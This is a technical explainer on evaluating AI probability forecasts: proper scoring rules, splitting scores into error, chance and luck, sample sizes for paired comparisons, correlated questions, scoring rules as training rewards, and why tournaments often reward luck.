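# Scoring AI forecasts when realized outcomes are a noisy view of the truth

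## What a forecast score measures and where chance enters

A probability forecast gives the chance of a future event as a number between 0 and 1. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and AI systems now produce them in bulk for elections, prices and football matches. To judge these forecasts, an evaluator waits for the events, scores each forecast against what happened, and averages the scores. But a single outcome is weak evidence of how likely it was. Suppose an AI system puts 70% on a central bank cutting its interest rate next month, and the bank does not cut. The forecast gets a poor score even if 70% was the right probability, in which case there was still a three in ten chance of no cut. One meeting isn't enough to tell whether the right number was 70%, 40% or 95%.

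The *realized outcome* is what happened, which evaluators usually code as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Here it is 0. The *latent probability* is the chance of the event given a stated body of information. Nobody observes it directly in the real world; the 70% was an estimate of it. An evaluator would like to know how far the forecast was from the latent probability, but can only measure its distance from the realized outcome.

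### The basic scores

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and a realized outcome into a number. In the versions used here, a lower number is better, so the score is a penalty.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the bank does not cut and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

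The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the same 70% forecast of a cut scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if there is a cut and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if there isn't. The Brier score of a single forecast cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who said 100% and was wrong receives an infinite penalty.

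Some questions ask for a number, such as next month's count of measles cases, and the forecaster answers with probabilities for a range of values. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) grades such forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe it as the Brier score for the event "the number is at most x", added up over every threshold x. If the forecaster names a single value, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. If 110 cases occur, a forecast of exactly 100 scores 10, and one that puts half the probability on 90 and half on 110 scores 5.

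Published figures do not all follow these conventions. Gneiting and Raftery write their scores so that higher is better. Aldous (2019) notes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that tournaments often use twice the squared gap, which gives the 50% answer a score of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Comparing Brier scores from different sources therefore requires first checking which convention each one uses.

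Under the Brier score, the log score and the CRPS, a forecaster cannot expect to gain by misreporting. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster's expected penalty, calculated from the forecaster's own belief, is lowest when the forecaster reports that belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. All three scores are strictly proper (the CRPS under a mild technical condition).

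Many natural-looking formulas fail the test, including the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which leaves out the squaring. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% lowers the expected penalty to 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

### Splitting a score into error and chance

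Call the forecast f and the latent probability p. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − f)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is f². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Most of the forecast evaluation theory that follows depends on this equation. The first term, (f − p)², is the forecaster's error, measured as the squared distance between the forecast and the latent probability. The second term, p(1 − p), does not contain f, so no forecaster can reduce it. Aldous suggests calling it "irreducible randomness".

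Suppose the latent probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.6. The forecast's error adds (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 to the expected score, and chance adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total is 0.22, less than a twentieth of which comes from the forecast's error.

Here are four forecasts of the same event, again with a latent probability of 0.7. The last column gives the chance that each forecast counts as right if an evaluator reads every forecast of 50% or more as a yes.

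| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Part due to error | Chance of being "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 30% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0 | 70% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 70% |

If the event doesn't happen, the 40% forecast scores best of the four and the exactly correct forecast comes third. If it does happen, the overconfident 100% forecast scores best. The correct forecast scores best only on average, since it doesn't come first under either outcome.

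The identity concerns expected scores. An actual score also contains a third term, (1 − 2f)(y − p), where y is the realized outcome. This term is the *outcome luck*, which depends on how the event turned out and averages to zero. If 70% was exactly right, the opening forecast's score of 0.49 was made up of 0.21 that was unavoidable on average and 0.28 of bad luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses the same three-way split and points out that the luck term vanishes at a forecast of 50%, since the score is then 0.25 whatever happens. The further a forecast is from 50%, the more luck affects its score. For the 60% forecast in the table, the luck term has a standard deviation of about 0.09, nine times the 0.01 that the error contributes. A single score is therefore close to worthless as evidence, and the number of questions matters a great deal.

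### The excess score

Since p(1 − p) is the same for every forecaster, it is natural to subtract it. The *excess score* is a forecast's expected loss minus the expected loss of forecasting the latent probability p. For the Brier score, this difference is (f − p)², the "part due to error" in the table, which is zero when f = p and positive otherwise.

Other strictly proper scores split in the same way, but with different formulas. In Waghmare and Ziegel's general form, the best possible forecast has an expected score equal to the rule's entropy, and any other forecast's expected score is higher by the rule's divergence. For the log score, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no event is p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)). With p = 0.7 and f = 0.6, the divergence is about 0.02, on top of an unavoidable entropy of 0.61. For the CRPS, the divergence is the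 squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the true one, integrated over all values.

Computing an excess score requires the latent probability p, which nobody knows in a real-world evaluation. An evaluator can still compare two forecasters on the same questions, because the unavoidable term is identical for both and cancels when their scores are subtracted. This comparison is central to Aldous's account of tournaments. Even when every latent probability is unknown, the difference between two contestants' total scores shows, in the long run, whose probabilities were closer to the truth. For example, if one forecaster answers 60% and another 70% on a long run of questions whose latent probability is 0.7, their average scores will settle 0.01 apart, which is the difference between their excess scores.

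The cancellation works only when both forecasters answer the same questions. A forecaster who knows every latent probability averages a Brier score of 0.25 on fair coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, though its skill is perfect in both cases. So an average Brier score of 0.10 is not good or bad in itself, and a system that scores 0.10 on one question set is not necessarily better than a system that scores 0.20 on another.

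### Why counting right answers is not enough

Most people would first score a forecaster by accuracy, which is how often the forecaster is right when 50% or more is read as a yes and anything less as a no. Accuracy is common in machine learning, where a picture either contains a cat or does not, and several recent benchmarks of AI forecasting have also used it, according to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025).

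Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as a proper but not strictly proper score, though writers sometimes call it improper. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has the same expected accuracy whether they report 51%, 70% or 100%, since all three count as a yes. Accuracy therefore gives them no reason to prefer the honest report.

The table shows that accuracy does not measure how far a forecast is from the latent probability, here 70%. Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 100% all have a 70% chance of being right, although their squared errors are 0.01, 0 and 0.09. Forecasts of 40% and 100% are equally far from the latent probability, but the 40% forecast has only a 30% chance of being right. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event whose latent probability is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% are both right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are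 0.24 and 0.40.

Accuracy is even less informative for unlikely events. If an event has a 2% chance, forecasts of 2% and 40% both count as a no, and both are right 98 times in 100, but an insurer who relied on the 40% forecast would badly misjudge the risk. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends using accuracy as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions but never as the main measure, which seems right.

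### Calibration and discrimination

The scores so far apply to one forecast at a time. Two further properties belong only to a collection of forecasts.

A forecaster has good *calibration* if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70 of every 100 events given a 70% probability occur. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones. For example, a forecaster who says 80% before most central bank meetings that cut rates and 20% before most that don't discriminates well, while a forecaster who says 50% before every meeting doesn't discriminate at all.

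A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which 100 cardinals elect one of themselves as pope, with a separate question about each cardinal. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 does become pope. This is a *base-rate forecast*, which equals how often similar events happen and involves no judgement about the particular case. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, among them the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. She plainly knew more than the first forecaster, but her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did.

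The Brier score ranks the two forecasters correctly. Summed over the hundred questions, the base-rate forecaster scores 0.99 and the second about 0.85. A strictly proper score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so evaluators use one as the main measure and then look at the two properties separately to see what went wrong. But one conclave is only one draw, and the order would have been reversed if an outsider had won.

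### Three gaps between a score and the truth

The random draw is the first reason a score against a realized outcome can misrepresent a forecast's quality. Its effect at least averages out over enough separate questions.

Recording error is a mismatch between what happened and how the question was resolved. If the bank cuts its rate and the organizers mark the question "no" by mistake, the 70% forecast scores 0.49 when it should have scored 0.09. Such errors are rare on questions about interest rates but more common where the wording is ambiguous or where software looks up the answers. Asking more questions of the same kind does not fix the problem.

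The forecaster may also lack information that other people have. The members of the bank's committee may know before the meeting how they will vote. An outsider's 70% is a poor forecast given what they know, but it may have been the best forecast available from what the newspapers contained. Scoring more questions does not remove this difference either, and it makes it hard to say what the latent probability is.

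### What "true probability" can mean

A "true probability" is defined only relative to a set of information. For example, the latent probability of a rate cut given everything public on the first of the month may differ from the probability given everything public on the tenth, and both can be correct.

How much of a forecast's expected score counts as error and how much as chance depends on the information used to define the latent probability. Suppose that before half of its meetings the committee privately leans towards a cut, and then cuts 90% of the time. Before the other half it has no leaning and cuts 50% of the time. Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart. Relative to public information, the latent probability is 0.7, so an outsider who forecasts 70% has an excess score of zero, and the whole expected score of 0.21 is due to chance. Relative to the committee's information, the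 latent probability is 0.9 or 0.5, so the same forecast is off by 0.2 each time and has an excess score of 0.04. The chance term is then 0.09 or 0.25, which averages 0.17. The expected score is still 0.21, but 0.04 of it now counts as error instead of chance.

Philosophers disagree about whether a single event has a probability. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, reviews many rival conceptions of probability, including frequency in a group of similar cases, one person's degree of belief, and a physical tendency of the situation. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* rejects the frequency view, arguing that even a prediction about a long run of tosses is a bet on one event, the run itself. An evaluator can score forecasts without settling this question, provided they state what information the probabilities are conditional on and keep to it.

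In a computer simulation, latent probability has a more precise meaning. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to forecast events in simulated worlds, saves the full state of a world at some moment and runs it forward. Each run depends entirely on that state and on a seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, so someone who knew both could work out every event with certainty. With the state fixed and the seed left open, the latent probability is the share of all possible continuations in which the event happens, and the researchers can estimate it by replaying the world many times. This removes the doubt about what p is, but the information gap remains because the models see a written report on the world and not the saved state. A model that reads the report perfectly is still in the position of the outsider who says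 70%, so an excess score of zero is, as Lee and colleagues put it, "not necessarily attainable from the report alone".

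## Choosing a scoring rule and the number of questions

An evaluator has to choose a proper score and the number of questions before the questions go out. In the examples below, the choice between the Brier and log scores changes the required number of questions by about a quarter. The size of the gap between two forecasters matters far more, since halving their errors can quadruple the number.

### How much luck enters each score

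The split of the Brier score into chance, luck and error is one case of a more general identity, which MacKay uses for any proper score on a yes-or-no question. Write H(p) for the rule's entropy, the expected loss that no forecaster can avoid. Draw H as a curve, draw the straight line that touches it at the forecast f, and read off the height of that line at 0 or at 1, whichever the outcome y turns out to be. That height is the loss. In symbols it is H(f) + H′(f)(y − f), where H′(f) is the slope of the curve at f. Adding and subtracting H(p) gives

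loss = H(p) + H′(f)(y − p) + [H(f) + H′(f)(p − f) − H(p)].

The term containing y is the outcome luck, and the term in square brackets is the excess score. The excess score can't be negative because H is concave, so a tangent line never passes below it. MacKay calls the luck term the "exposure" and the excess score the "penalty".

For the Brier score, H(p) is p(1 − p) and the slope is 1 − 2f, which gives back the earlier split:

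(y − f)² = p(1 − p) − (2f − 1)(y − p) + (f − p)².

For the log score, the slope is −ln(f/(1 − f)), the negative of the forecast's log odds. Under either rule, the standard deviation of the luck is the absolute value of the slope times √(p(1 − p)). The table gives this standard deviation for forecasts that are exactly right.

| Forecast, equal to the latent probability | Luck in one Brier score | Luck in one log score |
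|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.46 |

When a forecaster's probabilities are correct, luck affects the score most at forecasts of about 85% or 15% under the Brier score, and about 92% or 8% under the log score. Its effect shrinks as forecasts move from there toward 100% or 0%, because the outcome becomes nearly certain.

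That decline doesn't help overconfident forecasters. If the latent probability is 90% and the forecast is 99%, the luck has a standard deviation of 0.29 under the Brier score and 1.38 under the log score. The Brier slope never exceeds 1 in size, but the log score's slope is the log odds, which grow without limit in size as a forecast approaches 0 or 1. A handful of very confident forecasts can therefore largely determine an average log score.

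### What each rule counts as a bad error

A forecast that is off by a small amount e has an excess Brier score of e² at any latent probability p. Its excess log score is about e²/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2e² when p is 50% and 10.5e² when p is 95%. The log score therefore weights an error at 95% about five times as heavily as an equal error at 50%. MacKay also describes a *spherical score*, which puts more weight on errors near 50% and might suit someone who has to spot slightly biased coins.

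For larger errors, the excess log score also depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the latent probability is 90%. Forecasts of 85% and 95% have the same excess Brier score, 0.0025, but their excess log scores are 0.011 and 0.021. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts are equally far from the latent probability on opposite sides, the less confident one has the better expected log score.

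Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, under the Brier score, a flat forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the latent probability. If the chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000, someone who says "never" is expected to score better than someone who says 1 in 400. Under the log score, the person who said "never" gets an infinite penalty if the earthquake happens. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score where forecasts trigger alarms and overconfidence may lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. Choosing by the danger of overconfidence seems right, since neither rule is better in general.

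The Brier and log scores also differ on questions with more than two possible answers. MacKay imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second put more probability on the actual result but has a slightly worse Brier score (0.20 against 0.19, on a scale that halves the sum of squares), because the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster spreads probability over the false answers. The log score depends only on the probability of the actual result, so it ranks the second forecaster higher. This discrepancy does not arise when there are only two answers.

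### The paired difference and the number of questions

Most evaluations compare two forecasters who answered the same questions. Let their forecasts on one question be f and g. The difference between their Brier scores is

(f − y)² − (g − y)² = (f − g)(f + g − 2y).

The paired difference between the Brier scores of forecasts f and g takes one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and the two values are 2|f − g| apart. If the event's true probability is p, the paired difference has a standard deviation of 2|f − g|√(p(1 − p)) and an average of (f − p)² − (g − p)², the gap between the two excess scores.

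An evaluator who runs a two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the average paired difference lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To find a real difference 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), the true average has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the resulting formula for comparisons of language models: the number of questions is 2.8² times the variance of the paired difference, divided by the square of its average. If g is exactly right, so that g = p, this works out as

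n ≈ 31.4 p(1 − p)/(f − p)².

For events with a latent probability of 0.7, distinguishing a forecaster who says 0.7 from one who says 0.6 takes 31.4 × 0.21/0.01, or about 660 questions. If the second forecaster says 0.65 instead, it takes about 2,600. For events with a latent probability of 0.95, distinguishing a forecast of 0.95 from one of 0.90 takes about 600 questions.

These figures generously assume that the rival forecaster is exactly right. When both forecasters are wrong, the number of questions needed to separate them is 7.85 p(1 − p)/(p − m)², where m is the midpoint between their forecasts. If the latent probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.75 have a midpoint of 0.675, and separating them takes about 2,600 questions, even though one forecaster's error is twice the other's. If the midpoint equals the latent probability, the forecasters are equally good and no number of questions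 will separate them.

The formulas need p, so an evaluator can't apply them exactly in advance. MacKay uses an upper bound instead. Because 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the standard deviation of the average paired difference is at most δ/√n, where δ is the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of forecasts. An evaluator can compute δ before any question resolves. If two systems typically differ by 10 percentage points, the bound over 100 questions is 0.01. Luck alone can then easily produce a lead of 0.01, and a lead has to exceed 0.02 to be much evidence that one system is better. Detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 80% power would take at most about 785 questions, and a difference of 0.005 at most about 3,100.

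The bound covers only chance in the outcomes of the chosen questions. Generalizing to other forecasting questions also requires accounting for how the forecasters' relative skill varies from question to question. A standard error calculated from the spread of the paired differences includes both sources of variation.

MacKay applied a version of the bound to a World Cup prediction contest he had won at the University of York. He had won by 0.002 over 64 matches but estimated that a convincing margin would have been about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. The contest also had many entrants, which makes the winner's margin even harder to interpret.

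### Does the Brier score or the log score need fewer questions?

Under the log score, the paired difference has a standard deviation equal to the gap between the two forecasts' log odds times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. To distinguish a forecast of 0.90 from a true 0.95, the sample-size formula gives about 750 questions, compared with 600 under the Brier score. If 0.90 is the truth instead, the log score needs fewer questions than the Brier score, so neither score is always more efficient.

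| Latent probability | Wrong forecast | Questions with the Brier score | Questions with the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% (too cautious) | 600 | 750 |
| 90% | 95% (too confident) | 1,130 | 920 |

To see why, suppose one forecaster says 90% on every question and the other says 95%. Serafini and colleagues point out that, when forecasts are constant like this, the score difference depends only on how often the event happens, whatever the rule. The two scores are equal at a break-even frequency between the forecasts, which is 92.5% under the Brier score and about 92.8% under the log score. The log score's break-even point is further from 90%, so a true frequency of 90% is easier to recognise with the log score and a true frequency of 95% is harder.

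When an event is rare, even 10,000 outcomes may not be enough to tell apart two forecasts that differ threefold. In the earthquake study, Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 map cells, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, so about ten earthquakes would occur on average. They compared the correct forecast with one a third as high. The data were clear enough to choose the correct forecast 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the log score. Nearly all the rest of the time, they were too unclear to choose either forecast. When the lower forecast was the correct one, the data were clear enough to choose it only 15% of the time under either rule.

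When forecasters perform similarly, an evaluator who picks the scoring rule after seeing the results can also pick the winner, so the evaluation plan should specify the rule in advance.

### What pairing saves

Many evaluations report an average score and a standard error for each system and leave readers to compare the averages, which discards most of the information about the difference between systems. In the earlier example, the events have a latent probability of 0.7 and the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.7. If the evaluator treats the two averages as independent, the variance of their difference is five times as large, and the required number of questions rises from 660 to about 3,300. For forecasts of 0.90 and 0.95 when the true probability is 0.95, it rises from 600 to about 86,500. When an event doesn't happen, both forecasters get a bad score, and this shared variation hides the small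 difference between them unless the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each question.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the general case for pairing in language-model evaluation. By its formula, pairing lowers the variance of the difference between two models' scores by twice the covariance of those scores. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves. (The paper's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) When forecasters answer the same questions from similar information, their scores should often have a much higher correlation.

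For tests that mark answers right or wrong, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* warns against the shortcut of calculating the number of questions for an unpaired test and multiplying it by one minus the correlation. For the two forecasters above, this shortcut would wrongly give zero as the number of questions needed, because their scores have a correlation of exactly 1. Both scores depend on the same outcome and move in the same direction.

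Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 334 questions from Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.1352 and o3-pro 0.1386, each with a standard error of about 0.01. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap is only a quarter of its standard error, which is almost no evidence about which model is better. Pairing the forecasts by question would help, but probably not enough. By MacKay's bound, a gap of 0.0034 over 334 questions exceeds two standard deviations only if the models' forecasts typically differ by about 3 percentage points or less. The gap between o3 and the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, was 0.139, which is large enough to be clear without pairing.

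*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes a paired method that needs no formula for the variance. The evaluator takes the question-by-question differences, shifts them so that their average is zero, and draws 10,000 new samples of the same size from the shifted values. The share of samples with an average at least as extreme as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The report warns that separate confidence intervals "will struggle to detect" such gaps.

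But pairing cannot make up for a very small sample. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared different ways of organising a group of AI agents on 94 prediction-market questions. For seven of the ten pairs of configurations, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The other three differences were significant under resampling, but a paired t-test on the same data gave p-values of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. None met the stricter threshold required for ten simultaneous comparisons. When two reasonable tests disagree like this, the difference is unproven.

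### Simulated contests

In Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, the statistician Nikos Bosse used a simulation to test how often the better forecaster wins. He drew 1,000 latent probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and drew an outcome from each. A perfect forecaster reported the latent probabilities. Four others reported them with random errors of different sizes, added to the log odds to keep every forecast between 0 and 1. Bosse scored all five with the log score, ran paired t-tests, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

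The perfect forecaster averaged 0.501 and the worst one 0.581. Yet in a contest of 50 questions, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with errors half as large as the worst one's, off by 6.5 points on average, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the t-test was significant in fewer than half of the repetitions.

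These results agree well with the paired-difference formula. For the forecaster who is off by 6.5 points, the formula also gives about a 24% chance of winning over 50 questions, and it gives roughly 750 as the number of questions needed for 80% power. The formula's approximations therefore seem adequate, at least when latent probabilities range over the whole scale.

In the discussion under the post, a reader asked whether such a difference matters if 100 questions are too few to detect it. Bosse answered that being consistently off by 10 points does matter. For some uses, much smaller errors matter too. If a component works with probability 95% and a forecaster says 90%, the forecaster has doubled the estimated chance of failure, which matters for pricing a warranty. The excess Brier score for that mistake is only 0.0025.

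Differences between good AI forecasters and a well-informed market are likely to be about this small. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents forecast questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events and the price serves as a probability. An agent's edge is the market's Brier score minus the agent's own. The planned evaluation has 50 rounds of about seven questions, or 350 forecasts per agent. By the paper's calculations, this is enough to detect an edge of 0.02, but an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400 forecasts, an edge of 0.008 takes 2,200, and an edge of 0.003 takes 15,500.

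The paper illustrates this with simulated agents. They are named after real models, but their scores don't measure those models' performance. Three of the agents based their forecasts on the latent probabilities, with some noise, so they had a real advantage over the market. After 350 forecasts, their measured edges were between 0.003 and 0.005, and none was statistically significant.

The upper figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a one-sided test, which can detect only agents that are better than the market; a two-sided test would need about 27% more forecasts. They also assume that latent probabilities are 50% and that agent and market typically differ by 15 points. If the two differ by that much and the agent's edge is only 0.003, the agent is nearly as wrong as the market. If the agent was exactly right and the market was off by enough to produce the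 same edges, the test would need about 770 to 2,100 forecasts. The range of 2,200 to 15,500 is therefore reasonable for agents that disagree with the market a lot and are only slightly better on balance.

In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, the standard error of the edge grows in proportion to the forecast's disagreement with the market price. Their suggestion that bold forecasts, those far from the market price, shrink the standard error is therefore wrong. Bold forecasts can still make an evaluation more informative, but only when they are right, because a correct agent's edge grows with the square of the disagreement and so grows faster than the standard error. If the agent has no real insight, bold forecasts only add luck to its results.

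### Questions that are not independent

All the numbers so far are based on the assumption that each question provides separate evidence. Real question sets often contain groups of questions whose outcomes share a cause, such as ten questions about one election. Lu notes that economics questions often take this form, with separate questions on whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. One surprising inflation report affects all of them.

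The usual correction is the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent questions that would carry the same weight. For n questions in equal groups of m, with a correlation of r within each group, it is

n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

With 600 questions in 60 groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 600 questions are equivalent to about 160 independent ones. For the comparison of 0.6 with a true 0.7, the power falls from roughly 76% to 28%. To recover the lost power, the evaluator needs more groups. Writing more questions about the same 60 subjects would barely help, because the effective number of questions could never exceed 60/0.3, or 200, however large the groups became.

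The relevant correlation is between the paired differences, and it can be larger or smaller than the correlation between outcomes. Suppose one system gives the governing party better chances than another does in all ten questions about an election. If the party does unexpectedly well, the first system scores better on all ten. If the systems disagree in different directions from question to question, their gains and losses partly offset each other, even though the outcomes all depend on the same vote. At the extreme, "Will B win?" adds no evidence to "Will A win?" in a two-candidate race if each forecaster's answers add up to 100%.

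Miller gives a standard error for paired differences that handles groups of any size by summing the products of differences within each group. He also measured how much grouping affects the standard errors of single models' scores, though not on forecasting tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, where the same 250 mathematics problems appear in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the naive one, implying a correlation of about 0.28 within each problem. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore plausible for closely related questions, but an evaluator should estimate it from their own forecasting data.

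Software that does this correctly already exists. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes paired and grouped comparisons of language models, and according to its documentation, "every routine it implements is decades old". But these methods are not widely used. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

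Asking a model the same question several times creates another kind of group. Five answers average out some of the random variation in the model's forecasts, but all five are scored against the same outcome. An evaluator who counts 1,000 questions with five answers each as 5,000 observations will therefore greatly overstate the precision. The resampling procedure should draw whole questions, or whole groups when questions are related.

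An evaluator who repeats an ordinary 5% test every week as questions resolve, and stops at the first significant result, will find false differences much more than 5% of the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* provides confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator looks and whenever they stop. An evaluator who prefers the ordinary test has to fix the number of questions at the start and run it only after they have all resolved.

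### Scoring rules as training rewards

A developer can also train a forecaster by rewarding forecasts that score well. In theory, every strictly proper score rewards the same honest probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They used reinforcement learning to train five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download, on 7,076 questions from news events. The copies differed only in the reward: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, and two others that concentrate on errors at low probabilities or near 50%. Each model made eight forecasts per question, and training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely.

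The researchers then tested the models on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question. They restricted all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the log score at about 6.9 and so prevents infinite penalties.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 |
| Emphasis on low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.5223 |
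| Emphasis on the middle | 0.1731 | 0.5536 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 |

The 965 questions were more than enough to show that training helped. The Brier-trained model improved on the untrained one by 0.0213, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0118 to 0.0314, calculated by resampling whole questions.

There were far too few questions to rank the two best rewards. The Brier-trained and log-trained models differ by 0.0005 in Brier score. If their forecasts typically differ by 5 points, detecting such a gap could take up to about 80,000 questions by MacKay's bound. More questions would still not settle the ranking, because chance also affects training. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both training runs with three different random seeds, the order reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models alone ranged from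 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times the original gap. The researchers ran the other three rewards only once, so their places in the table are even less certain. The runs also used unequal amounts of computation, since one reward led to answers about seven times as long as another.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each trained model's improvement into less bias, more information and less noise. "Noise" here means unsystematic variation in the forecasts, such as a model forecasting 30% on one attempt and 45% on the next for no good reason, rather than luck in the outcomes. By their estimate, the Brier-trained model gained more from information (3.7% of the untrained model's score, against 1.3% for the log-trained model), while the log-trained model gained more from reduced noise (2.6% against 0.4%). The contrast went the same way when repeated with three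 seeds each. The division relies on a model of how forecasts arise, so it is less direct evidence than the scores, and it comes from one language model and one set of questions.

A developer can reduce this kind of noise without retraining the model. When the researchers took the median of five forecasts on each question, the Brier-trained model's score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. Taking the median did not reduce the luck in the 965 outcomes, because each question still had only one outcome.

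## Running a tournament that does not reward luck

Comparing two forecasters takes hundreds of questions. Finding the best of hundreds of entrants in a tournament is harder, because somebody is bound to be very lucky. Under some conditions the winner is almost never one of the best forecasters. A prize for first place also gives entrants a reason to report probabilities they don't believe.

### Why the best forecasters may never win

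Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 yes-or-no questions. The latent probabilities were 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each level. A contestant with an error of 0.1 gave a forecast for each question that was 10 percentage points too high or too low, at random. The contestant with the lowest total Brier score won.

In tournaments between two forecasters, the more accurate one usually won. A perfect forecaster beat a contestant with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments and one with an error of 0.2 in 99%. A contestant with an error of 0.1 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78%. Aldous also ran tournaments with 300 contestants, whose errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

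A simpler tournament, in which all 100 latent probabilities are 50%, shows why. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores exactly 25.0. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of 1.0 (Aldous gives 0.98), and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. If 300 contestants have errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, about 40 of them should beat the perfect forecaster.

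In this tournament, a contestant with error σ has an expected total of 25 + 100σ² and a standard deviation of 10σ. The luckiest of the 300 will typically finish about 1.5 points better than the perfect forecaster. A contestant with an error of 0.01 has no realistic chance of doing that, because luck changes their total by only about 0.1 points. With an error of 0.3, luck changes the total by about 3 points, but the expected total is 9 points worse than the perfect forecaster's. The chance is highest, at about 0.7%, for a contestant with an error of about 0.12, who is roughly the 120th most accurate.

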